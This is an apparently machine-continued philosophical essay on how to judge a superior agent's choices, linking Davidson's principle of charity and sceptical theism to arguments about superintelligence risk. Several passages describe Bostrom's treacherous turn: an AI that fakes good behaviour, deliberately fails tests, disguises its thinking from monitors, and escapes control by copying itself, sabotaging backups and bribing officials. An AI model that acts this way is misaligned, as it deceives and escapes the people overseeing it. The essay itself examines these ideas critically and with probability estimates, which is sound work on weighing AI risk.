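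If we would call an agent rational whatever it did, calling it rational would not help us predict its behavior. Dennett made a similar complaint about astrology, whose predictions can be so vague that almost any event seems to confirm them. *The Intentional Stance (2014)*, a critical blog post, discusses his example of a lectern. We could describe the lectern as wanting to stay where it is, and it would never do anything irrational, but we already knew it wouldn't move. Calling a superintelligence brilliant would be no more useful for prediction if we would say the same whatever it did.

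We need a standard of rationality to rule out any reasoning as implausible. In chess, it's easy to say what a good move is for, but a standard that covers every agent is harder to find. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) asks what it means to behave rationally and observes that Dennett leaves the full answer to a new theory.

Davidson argued that we can understand people only by assuming they are mostly rational, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of charity*. We can recognise a belief as mistaken only when we understand most of the beliefs related to it. For example, we can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold. If she seemed to be wrong about all of those, it would be more likely that we had misunderstood her.

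If nearly everything a superior agent does looks like a mistake, we have probably got its goal wrong, or don't understand it well enough to judge. But if we understand most of what it does and one choice looks wrong, the principle of charity gives us no reason to assume the choice was brilliant. Davidson warned that explaining irrationality too well turns it into "a concealed form of rationality".

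If a machine didn't mostly follow the basic principles of rationality, we would have no grounds for saying that it had goals, let alone that it was good at achieving them. This answers the objection that a superintelligence could have standards of reasoning quite unlike ours. Davidson considers a similar objection from someone choosing a house to rent. She prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, the medium one to a small one at $600, and the small one to the large one. When he calls this inconsistent, she answers that those are his standards, not hers. He concludes that he shouldn't have asked her to accept the standards, because anyone who has beliefs and desires at all must mostly follow the basic principles of rationality, whether or not they realise it.

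This doesn't settle every case, since Davidson admits there is no definite list of these principles. He was also stricter than Dennett about machines, and thought that knowing a computer's program isn't enough to credit the computer with beliefs. A modeller who only wants to predict a chess program can ignore that disagreement.

For Davidson, the clear cases of irrationality are those where people break their own standards. For example, someone might stay up late arguing with a friend about politics although he knows that he won't change the friend's mind, isn't enjoying himself, and thinks on balance that he should stop. The friend can see that this is a mistake without being wiser than he is, because the friend only needs to know what he thinks he should do.

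A less capable judge can sometimes check a machine in the same way. Suppose a chess program displays its estimated chance of winning after every move. One loss after a 99% estimate may be bad luck. But if the program loses a fifth of the games in which it displays 99%, its estimates are too high, and a beginner can discover this by counting the losses.

The admirer who explains away every blunder also risks holding on to a false assumption for too long, as Davidson once did. In Princeton, he walked into what he thought was his own house and found his neighbour's wife there. He wasn't surprised, because she often visited, though he was a little startled when she offered him a drink. He noticed that somebody had moved the furniture, and supposed that his wife had done it. Then he saw that much of the furniture was new. He finally realised that the whole room was a mirror image of his own, and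 that he was in the house next door. Each of his explanations was possible, but he should have questioned much sooner whether he was in his own house.

A judge starts by assuming that a superior agent is good at what it does. If the agent's record is excellent, one apparent blunder is a poor reason to drop that assumption, as the 7% figure shows. But if similar blunders keep preventing the agent from getting what it wants, the judge should stop inventing clever reasons for them. Dennett thought that as we discover more flaws in an agent's reasoning, we rely less on the intentional stance and more on the design stance. Go players can make this shift with KataGo for one kind of position at a time. If it ignores a threatened ring, they can blame the way it was trained and attack the ring, but if it ignores a threat elsewhere, they should still worry that they have missed a good reason for the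 move.

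## How can appeals to a superior mind mislead?

Philosophers of religion have long argued about when to assume that a superior agent has good reasons nobody can see, because the agent they have in mind is God, who is supposed to be perfect.

### A fawn in a forest fire

The *evidential argument from evil* is that the suffering in the world makes God's existence unlikely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out a well-known version, which William Rowe published in 1979:

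1. Some intense suffering could have been prevented by an all-powerful, all-knowing being without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any suffering like that.
3. So there is no all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being.

Rowe's example is a fawn that burns in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. He could think of no good that would justify God in allowing this, and inferred that there probably isn't one.

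In 1984 Stephen Wykstra objected to that inference. Roughly, he argued that you may infer "there is no X" from "I see no X" only if you would probably see an X if there were one. You can look round your kitchen and conclude that it contains no elephant. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, a doctor drops a needle, looks at it and announces that it's free of bacteria. Looking doesn't justify that conclusion, because the needle would look the same with bacteria on it.

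*Sceptical theism* is the view that our failure to see a reason God might have for allowing an evil is no evidence that there is none. Wykstra compared us to a one-month-old baby, who can't understand why her parents let her suffer some pains. Michael Bergmann added an argument about sampling, which an atheist could also accept. We have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are, just as a gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about all hot peppers.

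Rowe replied that a chess champion like Kasparov has a good reason not to explain his moves during a game, but a loving God would have a strong reason to explain why he allows terrible suffering, since the explanation would help people bear it. Sceptical theists answer that God's silence may also serve some good we don't know about. This answer is consistent, but it makes it hard to say what observation would count against their view.

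### What this scepticism costs

If God may have unknown reasons for allowing a fawn to burn, he may have unknown reasons for other things, including deceiving us. If someone suggests that the Earth is quite young and that God is deceiving us about its age, a sceptical theist can't dismiss this just because she sees no reason for God to do it. Jonback describes a similar objection by the philosopher Ian Wilks, who suggests that God might have created a world in which the Sun orbits the Earth and, for some unknown purpose, filled it with evidence to the contrary.

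Sceptical theists can answer that we don't have to rule out every possible deception before trusting our senses. This answer works better for the age of the Earth than for the promise of an afterlife, which many believers think we know about only because God has told us.

Critics also say that sceptical theism makes it impossible to know what to do. If you found a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death, you should obviously help. But if God allows suffering only when it serves a greater good, you might wonder whether a rescue would prevent that good. One reply is that God has commanded us to help, though this assumes we can tell which commands are really his. Another is that God may have a reason to *permit* an evil without needing it to happen. A parent might let a child neglect her homework so that she learns responsibility, without needing her to get a bad mark. On this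 view, you can rescue the child without frustrating any divine plan.

### The machine that passes every test

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, argues that people who fear superintelligence reason in much the same way. His main example is *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might gain control of the future and use it for goals that are bad for us. An obvious answer is to keep a new AI in a closed environment, test it many times, and release it only if it always behaves well.

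Bostrom replied that a hostile AI might behave well until nobody could stop it, like the machine that quietly calculated pi. He called this the *treacherous turn*. The AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that nobody worried about its abilities. If it suspected its programmers were monitoring its thoughts, it might change how it thought. It might even let them shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

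Sceptical theists deny that we can infer real evil from apparent evil. Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer real safety from apparent safety. Both appeal to a superior mind whose plans we may be unable to see. Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this similarity.

One objection is that Bostrom's argument leads to absurdity. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one may already be doing so, perhaps Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, to use Danaher's examples. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubts to David Hume's observation that no number of past sunrises proves the Sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but we sensibly ignore his point in daily life, and perhaps we should ignore Bostrom's doubts too.

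Danaher's second conclusion is that these possibilities seem absurd only because we are used to minds like our own. If so, we should worry even more than Bostrom does, stop all AI research, and hope that no machine has already turned against us. An AI's apparent benefits wouldn't reassure us, because they might be part of a plan that harms us later. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions, but he says that people in this debate need to agree on how likely something must be before they take it seriously.

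The comparison with Hume leaves out the fact that a machine may behave differently because it knows it's being tested, whereas the Sun doesn't know that anyone is watching it. Similarly, a restaurant inspector who always announces her visits can doubt that the kitchen is usually clean without doubting that the Sun will rise.

Wykstra's condition helps show when such doubts are justified. Good test results are strong evidence that an AI is safe only if an unsafe one would probably have done worse. This seems true of Watson, which showed no sign that it could plan a long deception. So one can take the treacherous turn seriously in a much more capable machine without suspecting every computer.

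Rowe's reply to the sceptical theists is that a loving God has a reason to explain himself. This doesn't work against Bostrom, because a hostile AI has a reason to hide its plans, as Kasparov does in a chess game. Danaher notes another difference that favours Bostrom. If God made the world, everything in it is some evidence of his intentions, whereas people who test a confined AI see it only in situations they have arranged.

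Still, the treacherous turn can't turn good behaviour into evidence of bad intentions. Suppose you begin by giving a 50% chance that an AI is safe, a 25% chance that it's unsafe and will fail your test, and a 25% chance that it's unsafe and will pass. If it passes, the chance that it's safe rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.25}\approx 67\%.$$

If both remaining kinds of AI would pass every further test of the same sort, a thousand more passes would leave the probability that the AI is safe at 67%. The treacherous turn explains why the probability stops rising, but not why it would fall below the original 50%. Passing tests could lower it that far only if unsafe AIs were more likely to pass than safe ones.

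### What would the designer want?

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against creationism by pointing to the panda's clumsy "thumb," a spur of bone used to strip bamboo. He thought a truly intelligent designer would have given pandas something better. In *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (Sober, 2007), the philosopher Elliott Sober says creationists can reasonably reply by asking how Gould knows what the designer wanted. But this reply also undermines their own position, because they can't predict what the designer would have made without knowing what he wanted.

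Sober compares testing the claim that an intelligent designer made the eye to predicting an eclipse. To predict when an eclipse will happen, we need the positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun as well as the laws of optics. We can find those positions without assuming that the laws are true or using observations of the eclipse itself. Likewise, the design claim predicts almost nothing about eyes, beyond their existence, until we add what the designer wanted and was able to do. We have no independent evidence of either. If we infer the designer's wishes from the eye itself, the claim will fit any eye.

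In *Where the design argument goes wrong*, Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan object that Sober's rule is too strict because it would exclude clearly valid everyday reasoning. They think the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't unify what we know. Arbital's alien machine gives their objection some support, since its cables would be evidence of a capable builder even if we didn't know the builder's aims. But that evidence would be little help in predicting what the builder would make next.

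With an AI, people can at least look for independent evidence by studying how its makers trained it, how earlier versions behaved and how it handles unfamiliar problems. That evidence may be misleading, but it is much better than inferring what a superintelligence would want from what seems sensible to us, as Yudkowsky did in 1998.

### Unknowable when convenient

Someone might argue that a superintelligence would destroy us to use our atoms. If a critic suggests that it might find living humans interesting enough to keep, the arguer might reply that the critic can't know what a superintelligence would find interesting. But by the same reasoning, the arguer can't know that it would find us less interesting than our atoms.

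*Selective inscrutability* means calling an agent unknowable to answer an objection and then treating it as predictable to reach a conclusion. Optimists might also do this by saying that a superintelligence's ethics would be too advanced for us to judge, and then assuring us that it would treat us well. Sandberg complained in 1998 about people who used unpredictability to end a discussion. People who use it selectively cut off only the other person's argument and continue with their own.

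The philosopher Rob Lovering made a similar objection to sceptical theism, as Danaher reports. Every argument for God's existence relies on some claim about what God would or wouldn't do. Lovering argued that if we can't know this when someone cites a burning fawn as evidence against God, we can't know it when someone argues for God's existence either.

We can reasonably call one thing about an agent unpredictable and another predictable, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does with Stockfish's moves and its victory, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on what we supposedly can't know.

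| What we can't know | What we predict | Is this consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's next move | It will beat a beginner | Yes, because we know its goal and its record |
| How a machine would escape | It will escape | Yes, but we need evidence that some escape route exists |
| A machine's final goal | It will resist being switched off | Yes, if survival is worth its cost for most goals it might have |
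| Whether it cares about people | It will use our atoms | No, unless we have separate evidence that it probably won't care |

The third case relies on instrumental convergence and is easy to misuse. The claim is about most of the machine's possible goals, so a critic can't refute it by naming one exception. But if the critic describes a large and likely group of exceptions, that is a reason to doubt the claim, and replying that the machine's goal is unknowable doesn't answer the objection.

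### Can anyone test the case for doom?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closer to theology than to science. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and published the essay on its website. They have a business interest in the question, since the book argues that governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence, but their arguments could still be right.

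Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that current training methods give AIs strange preferences that are almost impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, rather than for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They add that language models turned out to be easier to make friendly than Yudkowsky had led people to expect, but that he and Soares have always treated the new evidence as compatible with their views.

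The book answers that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning could apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but we rightly ignore the second possibility without specific evidence of a plot.

That is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of a plot. It's weaker as a defence of AI, because we know from long experience that people who bring cookies hardly ever poison them, and we have no similar record of what AIs do once they can safely ignore us. But people have seen AIs do much more than say they are friendly, and how an AI behaves when it has some real freedom is better evidence than how polite it is.

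One of the more detailed replies is S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, posted on the forum LessWrong. S.K. points out that no known AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that wanted to destroy us would gain nothing by trying now. No AI has tried, and if S.K. is right, both sides should expect that.

They also disagree about which behaviour counts as alien. The book's online material lists incidents such as chatbots flattering users excessively and the chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognisably human faults, and that Hitler was human. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person would start playing Hitler because of a badly written instruction, and adds that some chatbots have become obsessed with spirals.

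Sober thinks falsifiability, in Karl Popper's sense of logically ruling out some possible observation, is the wrong standard for testing theories. The claim that a coin is fair rules out no sequence of heads and tails, yet we can test it against the claim that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, which would make ten heads in a row about 357 times as likely. So it is useful to ask how the predictions of two rival theories differ. We can't learn much from the Grok incident if each side decides only afterwards whether it was alien or human.

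*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, largely accepts the complaint about testing. If present models behave well, a pessimist can say that future ones will be different, or that the present ones are hiding something. Understanding a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception might answer the second point, but not the first. The post finds the evidence from present models fairly reassuring, and asks safety researchers for testable claims. It also notes that sceptics disagree about why AI will be safe, and often rely on the general idea that we will make it safe by trial and error, as with earlier technologies.

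Yudkowsky and Soares reject that comparison because they think we get only one try. Engineers can test their methods while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range of capability between those two levels. Microsoft, for example, can't easily take over the world, but nobody can easily switch it off either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them.

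This disagreement should produce some different predictions. If hostile aims are common and AIs improve gradually, some AIs should be clever enough to plot but not to judge when they can succeed, and we should catch a few of them trying too early. If people look carefully throughout this stage and find no such attempts, that would be evidence against the pessimists. But finding none would be much weaker evidence if AI improves too quickly for such a stage to occur, or if all the hostile AIs are good at waiting.

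A claim that nobody can test in advance may still be true. Engineers can't test a dam against its worst flood before the flood comes, so they test the concrete and study the river's history. People can likewise test parts of the case for doom, such as whether training gives AIs the motives their makers intended. The less they can test, the less confident anyone should be that AI will lead to doom, or that it will be safe.

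### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

People often explain what a superior agent might do by telling a story. A story makes a general claim easier to imagine, but each added detail is another thing that could turn out to be false.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some AI escapes human control by 2040. A novelist then describes an escape in which the AI copies itself onto rented computers, makes money by trading shares, hires people who don't know who employs them, sabotages its makers' backups and finally bribes a politician. Give each of these five details a 70% chance, assuming that the escape happens and the earlier details are right. The probability of the whole story is

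$$0.2\times 0.7^5\approx 3.4\%.$$

A detailed story about how an AI escapes can't be more probable than the bare claim that it escapes, because whenever the story is true, the claim is true as well. Readers may still find the story more believable, because each event helps to explain the next. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

A story can still give someone a good reason to change their mind. If you thought no AI could escape because it would have no money, the part about trading shares might make you think escape is more likely. But the novelist's version should still seem much less likely than escape in general.

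Critics can make a related mistake by treating the story as the whole argument. Even if they prove that the novelist's version is impossible, they remove at most 3.4 of the original 20 percentage points, unless their objection also applies to other kinds of escape. Showing that no AI could get enough computing power without being noticed would lower the estimate far more than showing that this politician wouldn't take a bribe. S.K. makes a similar point about the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes only one of the ways a superintelligence might defeat us.

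Dividing a prediction into ten steps and giving each a 50% chance can also make it look absurd, because the combined chance is about one in a thousand. That estimate is too low if the agent can skip some of the steps, or if success at one makes the next more likely. For example, an AI that has already copied itself without anyone noticing is probably quite good at avoiding notice, which makes it more likely to succeed at later steps that also require secrecy.

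Reassuring forecasts also depend on several steps. For trial and error to keep AI safe, dangerous behaviour has to appear early enough, people have to notice it and find a real cure, and the companies have to use that cure. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 66%, although a second safeguard might work if the first one failed.

### Abilities nobody has shown

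Some arguments mislead by giving a superior agent whatever ability the next step requires. Someone might say, for instance, that a machine can talk its way past any guard because it's superintelligent, and that anyone who doubts this doesn't understand the word. But an agent can be better than every human at a task and still sometimes fail at it. If the best human persuader can get past one guard in a hundred, a machine ten times as successful still fails with ninety. It may have a good chance of getting out if it can try many guards, but a poor one if it has only a single attempt.

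Chaos is another reason not to assume that a superior agent will succeed, because it makes some things unpredictable. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that you could ask a well-behaved superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting those things. A hostile machine could presumably choose such plans too, but a suitable one may not exist for every goal.

The treacherous turn also depends on particular abilities. To hide its thoughts from programmers who inspect them, an AI must know or correctly guess what the programmers can see, and must keep planning in a form they won't recognise. It could be brilliant at physics and still be bad at this. Anyone who says it would succeed needs evidence about this kind of concealment, such as how often researchers find secrets they have planted in other models.

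An AI might of course fail a test on purpose, as Bostrom warned. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI has some dangerous skill, and that if it has the skill there is a 50% chance it will hide it. An AI without the skill always fails the test. If this one fails, the chance that it has the skill falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.1\times 0.5+0.9}\approx 5\%.$$

If you were certain that an AI with the skill would hide it, the probability that it has the skill would stay at 10%. Either way, its failure on the test gives you no reason to raise that probability.
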